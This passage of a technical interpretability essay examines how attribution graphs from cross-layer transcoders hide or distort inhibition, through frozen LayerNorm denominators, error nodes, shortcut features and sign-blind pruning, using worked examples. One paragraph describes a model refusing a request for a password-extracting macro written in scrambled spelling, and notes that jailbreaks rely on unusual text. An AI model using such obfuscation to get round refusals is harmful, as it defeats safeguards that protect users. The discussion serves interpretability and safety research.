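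Suppose the stream at one token is (6, 8, 0), which has a length of 10. After normalization, a target that reads the first coordinate receives 6/10 = 0.6. Now a feature adds 24 along the third coordinate. The length becomes 26 and the target receives 6/26, or about 0.23, so a target with a threshold of 0.5 would switch off. But the feature's edge to the target is zero, because the feature writes nothing along the first coordinate.

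Edges record subtractive inhibition, which mainly affects features that read the direction in which the inhibitor writes. Divisive suppression affects everything that reads the stream at the same token and layer. For example, a second target that reads the second coordinate would also fall by a factor of 2.6, from 0.8 to 0.31. Division also weakens inhibitory inputs as much as excitatory ones, so it pulls the total input towards zero but can't reverse its sign.

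In the graph, the source that wrote the 6 has an edge of +0.23 to the first target instead of +0.6. The edges still add up correctly, as they do with QK inhibition, so you can't detect the loss from their sum. Comparing two prompts can help detect it. If a source has the same activation on both, but its edges to all features at one token and layer are smaller by the same factor on one, a larger denominator is a likely cause.

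### What the frozen denominator leaves out

Let $x$ be the stream, $|x|$ its length and $u = x/|x|$ the unit vector along it. The derivative of the normalized stream is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{x}{|x|}\right) = \frac{I - uu^T}{|x|}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term, $I/|x|$, passes on a change in the stream, divided by the current length. The second term, $-uu^T/|x|$, accounts for the change in the length itself. Freezing the denominator keeps the first term and drops the second, which carries the divisive suppression.

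If a source adds the vector $\delta$ to the stream and a target reads the direction $v$, the source's contribution according to the full derivative is

$$\frac{v\cdot\delta}{|x|} \;-\; \frac{\delta\cdot x}{|x|^2}\;\frac{v\cdot x}{|x|}$$

The part before the minus sign is the ordinary edge. The part after it is the source's share of the stream's squared length, multiplied by what the target currently reads. In the example, the suppressing feature has a share of 24²/26², or about 85%, and the rest of the stream has the other 15%:

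| Source | Edge in the graph | Omitted term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the stream (6, 8, 0) | +0.231 | −0.034 | +0.197 |
| Suppressing feature (0, 0, 24) | 0 | −0.197 | −0.197 |
| Total | +0.231 | −0.231 | 0 |

The contributions from the full derivative always sum to zero because scaling the whole stream leaves the normalized stream unchanged. Restoring the omitted terms as ordinary edges would make the graph harder to read, since the edges would no longer add up to the target's preactivation. Researchers could instead list each feature's share of the stream's squared length separately, which takes one number per feature at each token and layer, whatever the target. A feature that writes against the rest of the stream can have a negative share, in which case it shortens the stream and strengthens other signals.

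The derivative is also only a local estimate. It gives the suppressing feature a contribution of −0.197, but removing the feature would raise the target's reading by 0.369. If the derivative were calculated at (6, 8, 0), before the feature writes anything, it would show no suppression, because a small addition at right angles to the stream barely changes its length.

### Neurons that turn down every logit

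*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies a real case of divisive suppression. *Entropy neurons*, found in the last MLP layer, have unusually large output weights but very little direct effect on the logits. They write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream has about a dozen such directions. The neurons' output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm scales down all the logits.

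Scaling down the logits makes the model less confident while mostly preserving the ranking of the tokens. A token with log odds of 3 against its only rival has a probability of about 95%. If all logits shrink by a third, its log odds fall to 2 and its probability to about 88%.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues set its activation to its average value and recorded the change in the model's loss, first with the LayerNorm denominator free to change and then with it fixed. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

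One of these neurons seems to hedge against confident errors. When GPT-2 Small reads a passage that repeats earlier text, it becomes very confident about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence of the text, which lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) by up to 70% during the second. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

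A transcoder feature that worked this way would have a near-zero edge to every output node, so it would look irrelevant. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons, and a CLT might spread a neuron's effect over several features. But in the local replacement model, the features and error nodes together reproduce the MLP's exact output, so some of them must write the part that increases the residual stream's norm.

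Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested what happens to such neurons when the denominator can't change. They replaced LayerNorm's denominators in GPT-2 models with constants, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. Holding each of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant denominators. Part of this change could come from the fine-tuning, since the effect also shrank in a fine-tuned control model that kept LayerNorm. Still, a local replacement model also has constant denominators, so changing a feature's activation there can't reproduce this kind of suppression.

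### A stream that keeps growing

In many models, the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Turner with observing this in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and found the same growth in their own 18-layer model.

Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that the growth makes room for new information. A layer could erase an earlier signal by writing its negative. It could also leave the signal in place and write new information at a larger magnitude, which increases the normalization denominator and so shrinks the earlier signal's contribution. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, for example, it would be about 4.3 times as long after 30 layers, and a signal written at the start would count for only 23% as much.

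In an attribution graph, writing the negative of a signal could produce negative edges to the features that read it, while drowning it out would only weaken the positive edges. If the conjecture is right, counting negative edges would underestimate how much models suppress old information. But the growth could be a side effect of something else.

The conjecture could also explain the long chains of similar features in per-layer graphs, such as the seven Copenhagen features. The model would have to keep amplifying information for it to stay readable as the residual stream grows. When a CLT collapses such a chain into a single node, the graph no longer shows the repeated amplification that counteracts suppression.

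Drowning out may not be traceable to any single feature, either. In the earlier example, 16 features that each add 6 in a separate new direction would lengthen the stream from 10 to 26, just as the single feature did. Removing any one of them would raise the target's reading only from 0.231 to 0.237, although all 16 together reduce it by 0.369. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would probably dismiss all of them.

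Some of the stream's length comes from a few coordinates that are large on almost every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found these *residual sinks* in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 models. The learned normalization weights for these coordinates are very small, for example 0.006 compared with an average of about 1. The coordinates therefore increase the normalization denominator but contribute little to the next layer's input, much like the output of entropy neurons.

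Qiu and colleagues tested whether this rescaling is useful by training models with 2 billion parameters. When they limited every value in the stream to 10, in a model whose attention layers had an explicit gate, the final loss rose by 0.003. When they added a learned gate after each normalization, which let the model rescale its signals directly, the loss fell by 0.006 and the largest value dropped from about 2,800 to 430. These results fit the idea that the large values exist to rescale everything else, although the differences in loss are small.

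Residual sinks are probably less of a problem for attribution graphs than entropy neurons. They don't depend on specific inputs, so they act more like a constant scaling factor than a response to the prompt. Explicit gates would give researchers a component to examine when signals are weak, but a gate multiplies signals, so a linear graph would also have to freeze the gate.

### How large the error is

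Baroni and colleagues measured the error that freezing the denominator causes for edges into the output. They estimated each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small in two ways. For the first estimate, they kept the final normalization denominator frozen, as an attribution graph does. For the second, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculated the denominator. Over 1,000 sequences, the two estimates differed on average by 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

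That error is large, but it doesn't carry over directly to transcoder features. A head's output combines many features, and the omitted term depends on how the output aligns with the rest of the stream. Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference for random neurons, though they measured the loss instead of a single logit. The 49% also includes errors in both directions, so it doesn't estimate how much suppression the frozen denominator hides.

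Two other results from Baroni and colleagues suggest that normalization matters less than this figure implies. Their GPT-2 models with constant denominators performed almost as well as the originals, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model on one filtered dataset. However, these models were overconfident, as one would expect if they had lost a way to reduce their logits. The team also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. Its estimates were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, so most of the error in that test must have come from other nonlinear steps.

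*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) separates the effects of normalization from more specific responses in *self-repair*, where other components of a model compensate for a removed component. Removing a component also changes the normalization denominators, which can make unrelated components look stronger. When the researchers fixed GPT-2 Small's denominators at their original values, their score for detecting true backup components rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Normalization had therefore added a general increase across the model but had not created the backup signal.

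The same test could help show whether inhibition works through normalization. If an ablation makes a target more active, a researcher can repeat the ablation with the denominators frozen. If the increase disappears, it came through normalization, but if it remains, it must have another cause, such as subtractive inhibition or a change in attention.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing denominators explain one of the main discrepancies between the local replacement model and the original. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions but differed greatly in size. A frozen denominator could produce this pattern. If a perturbation adds 24 to the first coordinate of (6, 8, 0), a target reading that coordinate gets 30/10 = 3.0 with the frozen denominator and 30/31.05 = 0.97 with a recomputed one. As the perturbation grows, the reading increases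 without limit if the denominator is frozen but never exceeds 1 if it is recomputed.

This explanation is only a suspicion, because the CLT's reconstruction errors also build up over layers and could change the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues already froze the original model's attention patterns for this comparison. Freezing its normalization denominators as well would help test the explanation. If the sizes then matched much better, normalization would be the likely cause.

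Newer methods still treat normalization as constant. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does so when it builds attribution graphs from a CLT, and it also holds attention and the MLPs' nonlinearities constant. One alternative would be to train a CLT on one of Baroni and colleagues' models, whose denominators are already constant, so freezing them adds no error. But the largest of these models has only 1.5 billion parameters, and they lack the divisive suppression that a researcher might want to study.

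## Error nodes and replacement features that compute differently from the model

An attribution graph leaves out suppression through attention and normalization because researchers freeze both. It should capture inhibition through the MLPs better, since CLT features replace them. But the CLT misses part of the MLPs' output, and it can reproduce the rest by a different mechanism from the model's.

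### Inhibition that ends up in an error node

Error nodes hold the part of the MLP output that the CLT fails to reconstruct. They have no incoming edges, so the inhibition they carry can't be traced back to any feature.

Suppose a feature causes a later MLP to write something that lowers a target's preactivation by 1.0. If the CLT reproduces only −0.2 of this, the error node supplies the other −0.8. The CLT can also overshoot, or even get the sign wrong:

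| What the CLT does | Edge from the feature | Edge from the error node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the output exactly | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Reproduces too little | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Reproduces too much | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Gets the sign wrong | +0.3 | −1.3 | −1.0 |

With an edge of −0.2, the feature seems to have only a fifth of its true effect. The edges still add up to the correct total in every case, so summing them doesn't reveal the problem. A researcher can't trace the error node's −0.8 back to the feature, because no edge connects them. Error nodes are constants in the local replacement model, so removing the feature there raises the target by only 0.2, when in the original model it would raise it by 1.0.

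Inhibition can also be missing from the graph entirely. Suppose an MLP output would contribute +2.0 to the target, but the CLT has no feature for that output. An earlier feature suppresses the neurons that produce it, so they contribute only +0.5. The graph then has an edge of +0.5 from the error node, but it doesn't show the reduction of 1.5 because error nodes have no incoming edges. Researchers can add a silenced feature to a graph by hand, but they can't do that here because the CLT has no such feature.

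### How much the errors contain

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest one on Haiku, even though the Haiku CLT has three times as many features. If these figures compare squared lengths, as such measures usually do, a typical error is about 34% as long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model and 47% as long in Haiku. The missing share of a particular edge could be much larger or smaller, because it depends on the direction the target reads from.

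To find out how much the errors matter for whole graphs, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Both start from the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence $I_n$ is the total strength of its paths to the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that starts at tokens of the prompt and not at errors:

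$$R = \frac{\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} I_n}{\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} I_n + \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{errors}} I_n}$$

The *completeness score* gives partial credit. For each node $t$ that receives edges, let $e_t$ be the share of its input that comes from error nodes. The score averages the remaining share over all such nodes, in proportion to their influence:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

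If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is. But the replacement score falls with each step, to 0.9³, or about 0.73, after three steps from a token to the output.

This difference shows up when Ameisen and colleagues compare a CLT with per-layer transcoders on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Draye and colleagues report approximate scores for the CLTs they trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B:

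| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 18-layer model, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| CLTs by Draye and colleagues | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The per-layer transcoders explain almost as much of each node's input as the CLT does, but much less of the route back to the prompt. Their longer paths seem to account for most of this difference. On the Copenhagen prompt from earlier, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so the match may be partly luck.

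The higher scores in the last row don't mean that those CLTs are better, because the models and prompts differ. The features of those CLTs explain only about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, which is no more than the Haiku CLT explains.

Both scores ignore signs, which is a more basic weakness when studying inhibition. Suppose a target receives +8.0 and −1.0 from features and −1.0 from an error node. The features account for 90% of its total absolute input but only half of its inhibition. A graph with a high completeness score could therefore have most of its inhibition coming from error nodes. Nobody seems to have published a version of the score for negative edges alone.

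Reducing the errors has also proved difficult. In their joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned per-layer transcoders with skip connections so that GPT-2's output would change less when the transcoders replaced all its MLPs. The KL divergence between the original and modified models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Skip connections, which add an unrestricted linear path around the features, lowered the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score on GPT-2. The researchers think these paths may carry errors forward from earlier layers. Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

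### A refusal whose origin the graph doesn't show

Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for an office macro that would find and extract passwords, but scrambled the spelling and capitalization of most of the request. The model refused anyway. The attribution graph contained refusal-related features at the point where the reply began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

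A safety researcher might want to know whether the scrambling made a refusal less likely and, if so, whether the harmful words failed to excite the refusal features or something else inhibited them. These two explanations would look the same in the attribution graph, because the error nodes hide any features that the scrambled words should have activated.

Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the result, because the prompt is unlike the text they trained the CLT on. But many jailbreaks depend on unusual text, so the graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain.

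### One feature in place of a chain

Even a CLT with no reconstruction error could mislead, because it might produce the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. For example, the CLT collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1. In the per-layer graph, some of those features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has the same dynamic, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

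The Copenhagen chain is excitatory, but a CLT could absorb an inhibitory step in the same way. Suppose feature A adds 3.0 to an intermediate feature M, a suppressor S subtracts 2.0, and M passes the remaining 1.0 on to a target T. A CLT without M has at least two ways to give T the correct input:

| Version | Edges | Where the inhibition appears |
|---|---|---|
| With M | A to M +3.0, S to M −2.0, M to T +1.0 | From S to M |
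| A and S write to T directly | A to T +3.0, S to T −2.0 | From S to T |
| One feature for "A together with S" | That feature to T +1.0 | Nowhere |

If A and S write to T directly, the graph still has a negative edge, but it points to T instead of M. This shortcut also fails on prompts where S is active without A. In the original model, M would already be inactive on those prompts, so S would have no effect on T, but the shortcut would still subtract 2.0. Training on such prompts may lead a CLT to learn separate features, such as one for A without S that adds 3.0 to T and another for A with S that adds 1.0. The inhibition then appears only as the difference between two positive contributions, and a graph for a single prompt contains just one of them.

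So in principle, an inhibition inside a collapsed chain can disappear from the graph. Nobody has yet documented a case in a language model, and doing so with CLT graphs alone would be hard because the missing step produces no error.

### Exceptions inside an encoder

*Feature absorption* can hide inhibition even without a chain. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on inputs that fit both. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. Activating both a general U.S. cities feature and a New York feature would increase the sparsity penalty, so training can produce a general feature that doesn't activate for New York.

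The general feature's encoder can make this exception by having a negative dot product with whatever in the residual stream is specific to New York. This negative weight may never appear in a graph. The general feature is inactive when the text is about New York, so it has no node, and when the text is about Chicago, nothing specific to New York is present to inhibit it. If a researcher adds the general feature by hand to a graph about New York, the negative edge appears, but it may mislead readers into thinking that the model stops treating New York as a city, when the exception may exist only in the CLT.

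Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training creates such an exception. The original model in this experiment is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It handles every input separately, using

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then repeated one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$. It had memorized the data point, even though the original model treats $p$ like any other input. How much the transcoder memorized depended on how often the point was repeated multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

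The encoders of the features for the first three inputs also rotated, so that these features were no longer active on $p$. An encoder of (1, −0.5, −0.5) for the first input would do this, since its dot product with $p$ is zero. But the second and third inputs would then inhibit the first input's feature, which they never do in the original model. On the input (1, 1, 0), for example, the feature would have a preactivation of 0.5 instead of 1. An attribution graph could show this as an inhibitory edge.

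Olah presents the work as very preliminary, and the toy model is far simpler than a language model. Still, real CLT training shares both of the toy model's conditions, because ordinary text contains many repeated passages and researchers push for sparsity.

Larger CLTs reduce the errors but may make this problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the CLT grew. If the model has one general way to suppress "during", a CLT might split it into many narrow edges, each visible on only some prompts.

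### Why training may favour shortcuts

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that CLTs tend to skip intermediate steps because their training objective favours doing so. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways a pair of inputs can differ. One neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs and is active only if both pairs differ.

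The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second one. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four detected the input combinations for which the whole expression is true, and each of the other four detected a pair whose inputs are the same. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second layer used the intermediate results, as the original model's does.

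The shortcut also changed the inhibition. In the original network, all the weights from the four intermediate results to the second-layer neuron are positive. In the CLT, the four features for true combinations write positively to the final output and the other four write negatively, so their contributions cancel when the expression is false. Some of these negative weights may only reflect how the researchers standardized the outputs, which puts the value for "false" below zero. Even so, a graph of the CLT would show features inhibiting the final output, whereas the original second layer adds up evidence and compares it with a threshold.

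The sparsity penalty explains this, because it increases only slightly when an active CLT feature writes to more layers. If a feature writes with equal strength to nine layers, the combined length of its decoder vectors, which the penalty uses, is only three times that of a single one. The tanh reduces the difference further. Suppose the penalty for one feature with one decoder vector is tanh(1), or 0.76. The total for nine such features is 6.9, while the penalty for a single feature that writes to all nine layers is tanh(3), or just under 1.0.

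If this argument is right, CLTs should use more features in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. This was the case in GPT-2 Small, where the first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders the contribution grew roughly linearly with depth. But this measurement included only edges with positive weights, so we don't know whether inhibitory edges also shift to early layers.

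The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different accounts of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software licence and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contains a group of features for words related to selling and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Weakening them on the licence changed the prediction to "selling", which suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds a small memorized correction. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph, where the behaviour looked like pure memorization.

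They acknowledge that the CLT could be right about the licence and the per-layer transcoders wrong, since nobody knows the true circuit. There is fairly good evidence that the verb features do something real, but it does not rule out that the model also has a direct memorized route.

### Objections to the argument

One reader of the study suggested testing both kinds of transcoder on inputs other than the 16 training cases. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers liked the test but thought faithfulness was a stronger requirement than correct predictions, since two circuits can multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every product.

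The dispute matters less for inhibition than it seems. If a CLT produces the same output as the original model on every input, a researcher can use it to predict how the output changes when the text changes. But matching outputs do not establish that one feature suppresses another, because that is a claim about a step inside the model.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole Boolean expression and thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that a CLT should reveal how the original model solved the task, and that the toy network solved it in two steps. They also argued that one would expect a CLT to miss middle-layer features, given its training objective, though they agreed that they needed more examples.

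The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers is penalized nine times as much as writing to one. They had not tried it, but a reader who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a similar penalty reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be the reason, since in the example above the change would raise the penalty on the nine-layer feature from tanh(3) to tanh(9), an increase of less than 1%.

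### Whether another kind of transcoder would help

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers the way cross-layer transcoders can, so if one feature suppresses another halfway along a chain, the graph is more likely to include both features and an edge between them. But the chain is also longer and loses more of its influence to error nodes, so inhibition that a cross-layer shortcut would hide can be lost to errors instead.

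Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful within a layer, since Olah's example has only one layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 with those of the MLPs they imitate. The Jacobians' entries have signs, so the comparison is a direct check on excitation and inhibition. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity with the MLPs was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the MLPs' own neurons. Features that closely resembled single neurons explained nearly all of the transcoders' similarity.

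A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a transcoder has learned the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a network whose true features are known. The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did much worse, with an average similarity of 0.465. The sign of an edge depends on a dot product with a feature's output vector, so an error of this size could change whether a weak edge appears inhibitory.

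Olah suggests including the Jacobian in the training objective, by penalizing

$$\left\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\right\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. This would directly penalize inhibition that the transcoder invents. Comparing full Jacobians is very expensive, but one can estimate the difference cheaply by multiplying both by random vectors. In the absolute-value experiment, the penalty removed the memorized feature, though the features for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated.

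The penalty may not work as well in a language model, because a transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match might also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain small effects unrelated to that feature, and a transcoder that copied them would reproduce this interference.

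A CLT whose features could write only to the next few layers would be a compromise between the two designs. *Unfaithful Circuits* suggests a limit of about five layers. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to fewer than 400, so training would take much less compute. It would also prevent the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip any step within its range.

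*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It gives a CLT one budget of active features for all layers, and the CLT learns how to divide it during training. This avoids forcing features into layers that do little, but it might also make it easier for early layers to do the work of later ones. The study evaluates its circuits with replacement and completeness scores, which can't detect this because a lookup table with no reconstruction error would get a perfect score on both.

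Researchers can also train a transcoder to have few connections as well as few active features, using a learned mask that sets most of the virtual weights to zero. Each feature then depends on a limited set of earlier ones on every prompt. This could help with strong suppressors, which scores based on joint activity miss. Removing a suppressor's negative weight would make its target active at the wrong times and worsen the reconstruction, so training favors keeping the connection. The approach is still at an early stage, and in a trial on a model with 70 million parameters, many features never became active. The transcoder also takes attention patterns and normalization from the original model. Having few connections would make an inhibitory edge easier to find but would not make it faithful, because a transcoder with few connections can still learn the wrong mechanism.

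## How pruning treats negative edges

Pruning removes most edges from an attribution graph, so a negative edge may be missing from the final graph even if it correctly describes the original model. The standard algorithm, by Ameisen and colleagues, ranks nodes and edges by a score that ignores signs. It doesn't single out inhibitory edges, but it can keep a feature's excitatory inputs and delete the inhibitory ones that offset them.

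### How the influence score works

The algorithm uses the same measure of influence as the replacement and completeness scores. It starts from a matrix of scaled absolute edge weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source:

$$\bar A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_r |A_{r\to t}|}$$

An entry of 0.2 means that the source supplies a fifth of the target's total input by magnitude, whether it pushes the target up or down.

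Multiplying the entries along each path, and adding up all the paths between each pair of nodes, gives the matrix $B$:

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I-\bar A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers paths with one edge, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. The graph has no loops, so the series ends after a finite number of terms. A node's influence is then its total path strength to each output token, weighted by that token's probability $p_k$:

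$$I_s = \sum_k p_k\,B_{ks}$$

(Taken literally, the published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the probabilities on the wrong side. This would give every node a score of zero, because output nodes send no edges. The accompanying text describes the calculation correctly.)

The score can be pictured as a random walk backwards through the graph, starting at an output token chosen according to the tokens' probabilities. At each node, the walk picks one input at random, with probability equal to that input's share, so an input with a share of 0.2 has a 20% chance. A node's influence is proportional to the chance that the walk passes through it. The walk is as likely to follow an edge of −2.0 as an edge of +2.0 into the same target.

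### Cutting nodes, then edges

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the most influential ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scales the rows of the smaller graph again, recalculates the influence of the remaining nodes, and gives each edge a score:

$$\text{score}(s\to t) = \bar A_{ts}\,I_t$$

For an output node, the token's probability replaces $I_t$. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

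Ameisen and colleagues describe the two thresholds as "very roughly speaking" the share of influence on the logits that survives pruning. The 80% threshold applies to the sum of all the nodes' scores, which counts a chain of three nodes three times, so keeping 80% of that sum is different from explaining 80% of a logit. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand to balance keeping important paths against making the graph readable.

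The second cut compares all edges in the graph, so whether a negative edge survives depends heavily on its target's influence. An edge that supplies 40% of the input to a target with an influence of 0.005 scores 0.002, while one that supplies 2% of the input to a target with an influence of 0.3 scores 0.006. The algorithm would delete the first edge sooner, even though it might be the main inhibitor of its target.

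### An inhibitor that falls below the cut

Suppose a graph has one output node, which receives +5.0, +2.8 and −2.2 from three sources that have no inputs of their own. The absolute values add up to 10, so the shares are easy to work out:

| Source | Edge to the logit | Share with absolute values | Share with negative edges set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exciter | +5.0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Second exciter | +2.8 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
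| Inhibitor | −2.2 | 0.22 | 0 |

Measured by absolute value, the two excitatory sources account for 78% of the influence. Adding the inhibitor would take the total to 100%, which is over the 80% limit, so the algorithm deletes the inhibitor. The three sources together contribute 5.6 to the logit, but the remaining two contribute 7.8, so the total in the pruned graph is 39% too high.

The second scaling then changes the shares of the two exciters to 0.64 and 0.36. These add up to 1, which hides the gap by making the exciters look like the logit's only inputs.

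With so few nodes, the result depends on how the code handles the threshold. The published node cut drops the node that would cross the threshold, while the edge cut keeps the edge that crosses it. If the node cut also kept the node that crosses it, the inhibitor would survive. In a real graph with thousands of nodes, one node near the threshold makes little difference, but pruning still removes any inhibitor well below it.

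The rule would also have pruned an exciter with an edge of +2.2, so it treats the two signs equally. But deleting an exciter makes the remaining total too low, while deleting an inhibitor makes it too high. If pruning removes an exciter and an inhibitor of equal size, the total stays correct even though the graph is missing both.

### Setting negative edges to zero

Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values in their pseudocode, but they mention a simpler alternative, which is to set all negative edges to zero before scaling. The choice matters a great deal for inhibition because a path's strength is the product of its edge weights, so setting one edge to zero reduces the whole path's strength to zero.

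In the example, the inhibitor's share falls from 0.22 to 0, so the algorithm would delete it at any threshold below 100%. At 80%, it would also delete the second exciter, because the first has a share of 0.64 and the two together make up 100%. That would leave +5.0, which is closer than 7.8 to the true total of 5.6, but only because the deleted exciter and inhibitor are similar in size.

Pruning also gives a score of zero to features further back in the graph that affect the output only by activating an inhibitor, and to the tokens that activated those features. A feature that raises the logit by suppressing an inhibitor gets no credit for doing so, because its path to the output contains two negative edges.

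Setting negative edges to zero could still be reasonable for someone who only wants to know what pushed the model towards a token. It is a poor choice for studying refusals or hallucinations, where the important step may be that one feature inhibited another.

### Paths that cancel

When pruning uses absolute values, it counts inhibitory paths as if they were excitatory. A feature with two paths of opposite sign to the same logit gets credit for both, even if they nearly cancel.

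Suppose a logit receives +4.0 from feature $m_1$, −3.0 from feature $m_2$ and +3.0 from feature $r$. A fourth feature, $s$, supplies all the input to both $m_1$ and $m_2$, so removing $s$ would silence them both:

| Feature | Edge to the logit | Influence | Change in the logit if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | None | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| $m_1$ | +4.0 | 0.4 | −4.0 |
| $m_2$ | −3.0 | 0.3 | +3.0 |
| $r$ | +3.0 | 0.3 | −3.0 |

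The feature with the smallest effect on the logit has the highest score. The influences add up to 1.7, so the 80% limit is 1.36. The algorithm keeps $s$ and $m_1$, whose influences total 1.1, and stops because adding either of the others would bring the total to 1.4. The pruned graph shows one excitatory path, from $s$ through $m_1$ to the logit, with a final edge of +4.0. Removing $s$ would lower the logit by only 1.0, but a reader of the pruned graph would expect a drop of 4.0.

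$s$ may still be important, since it drives two strong effects that a researcher might well want to know about. The score also treats a path with two negative edges (disinhibition) the same as a path with two positive edges of the same size.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, uses a measure of this kind to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen identified features that represent the planned word and measured how much of the total flow from the prompt to the logits passed through them. When the correct article was "an", this share tended to be larger on prompts that the model got right. When the correct article was "a", the share tended to be smaller on those prompts, though the pattern was weaker.

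If the flow ignores signs, as Ameisen and colleagues' influence score does, a planning feature adds to the share whether it promotes or opposes the correct article, so the measure alone can't explain the reversal. Hanna and Ameisen also changed the planning features directly, which strongly affected the "an" prompts and had almost no effect on the "a" prompts.
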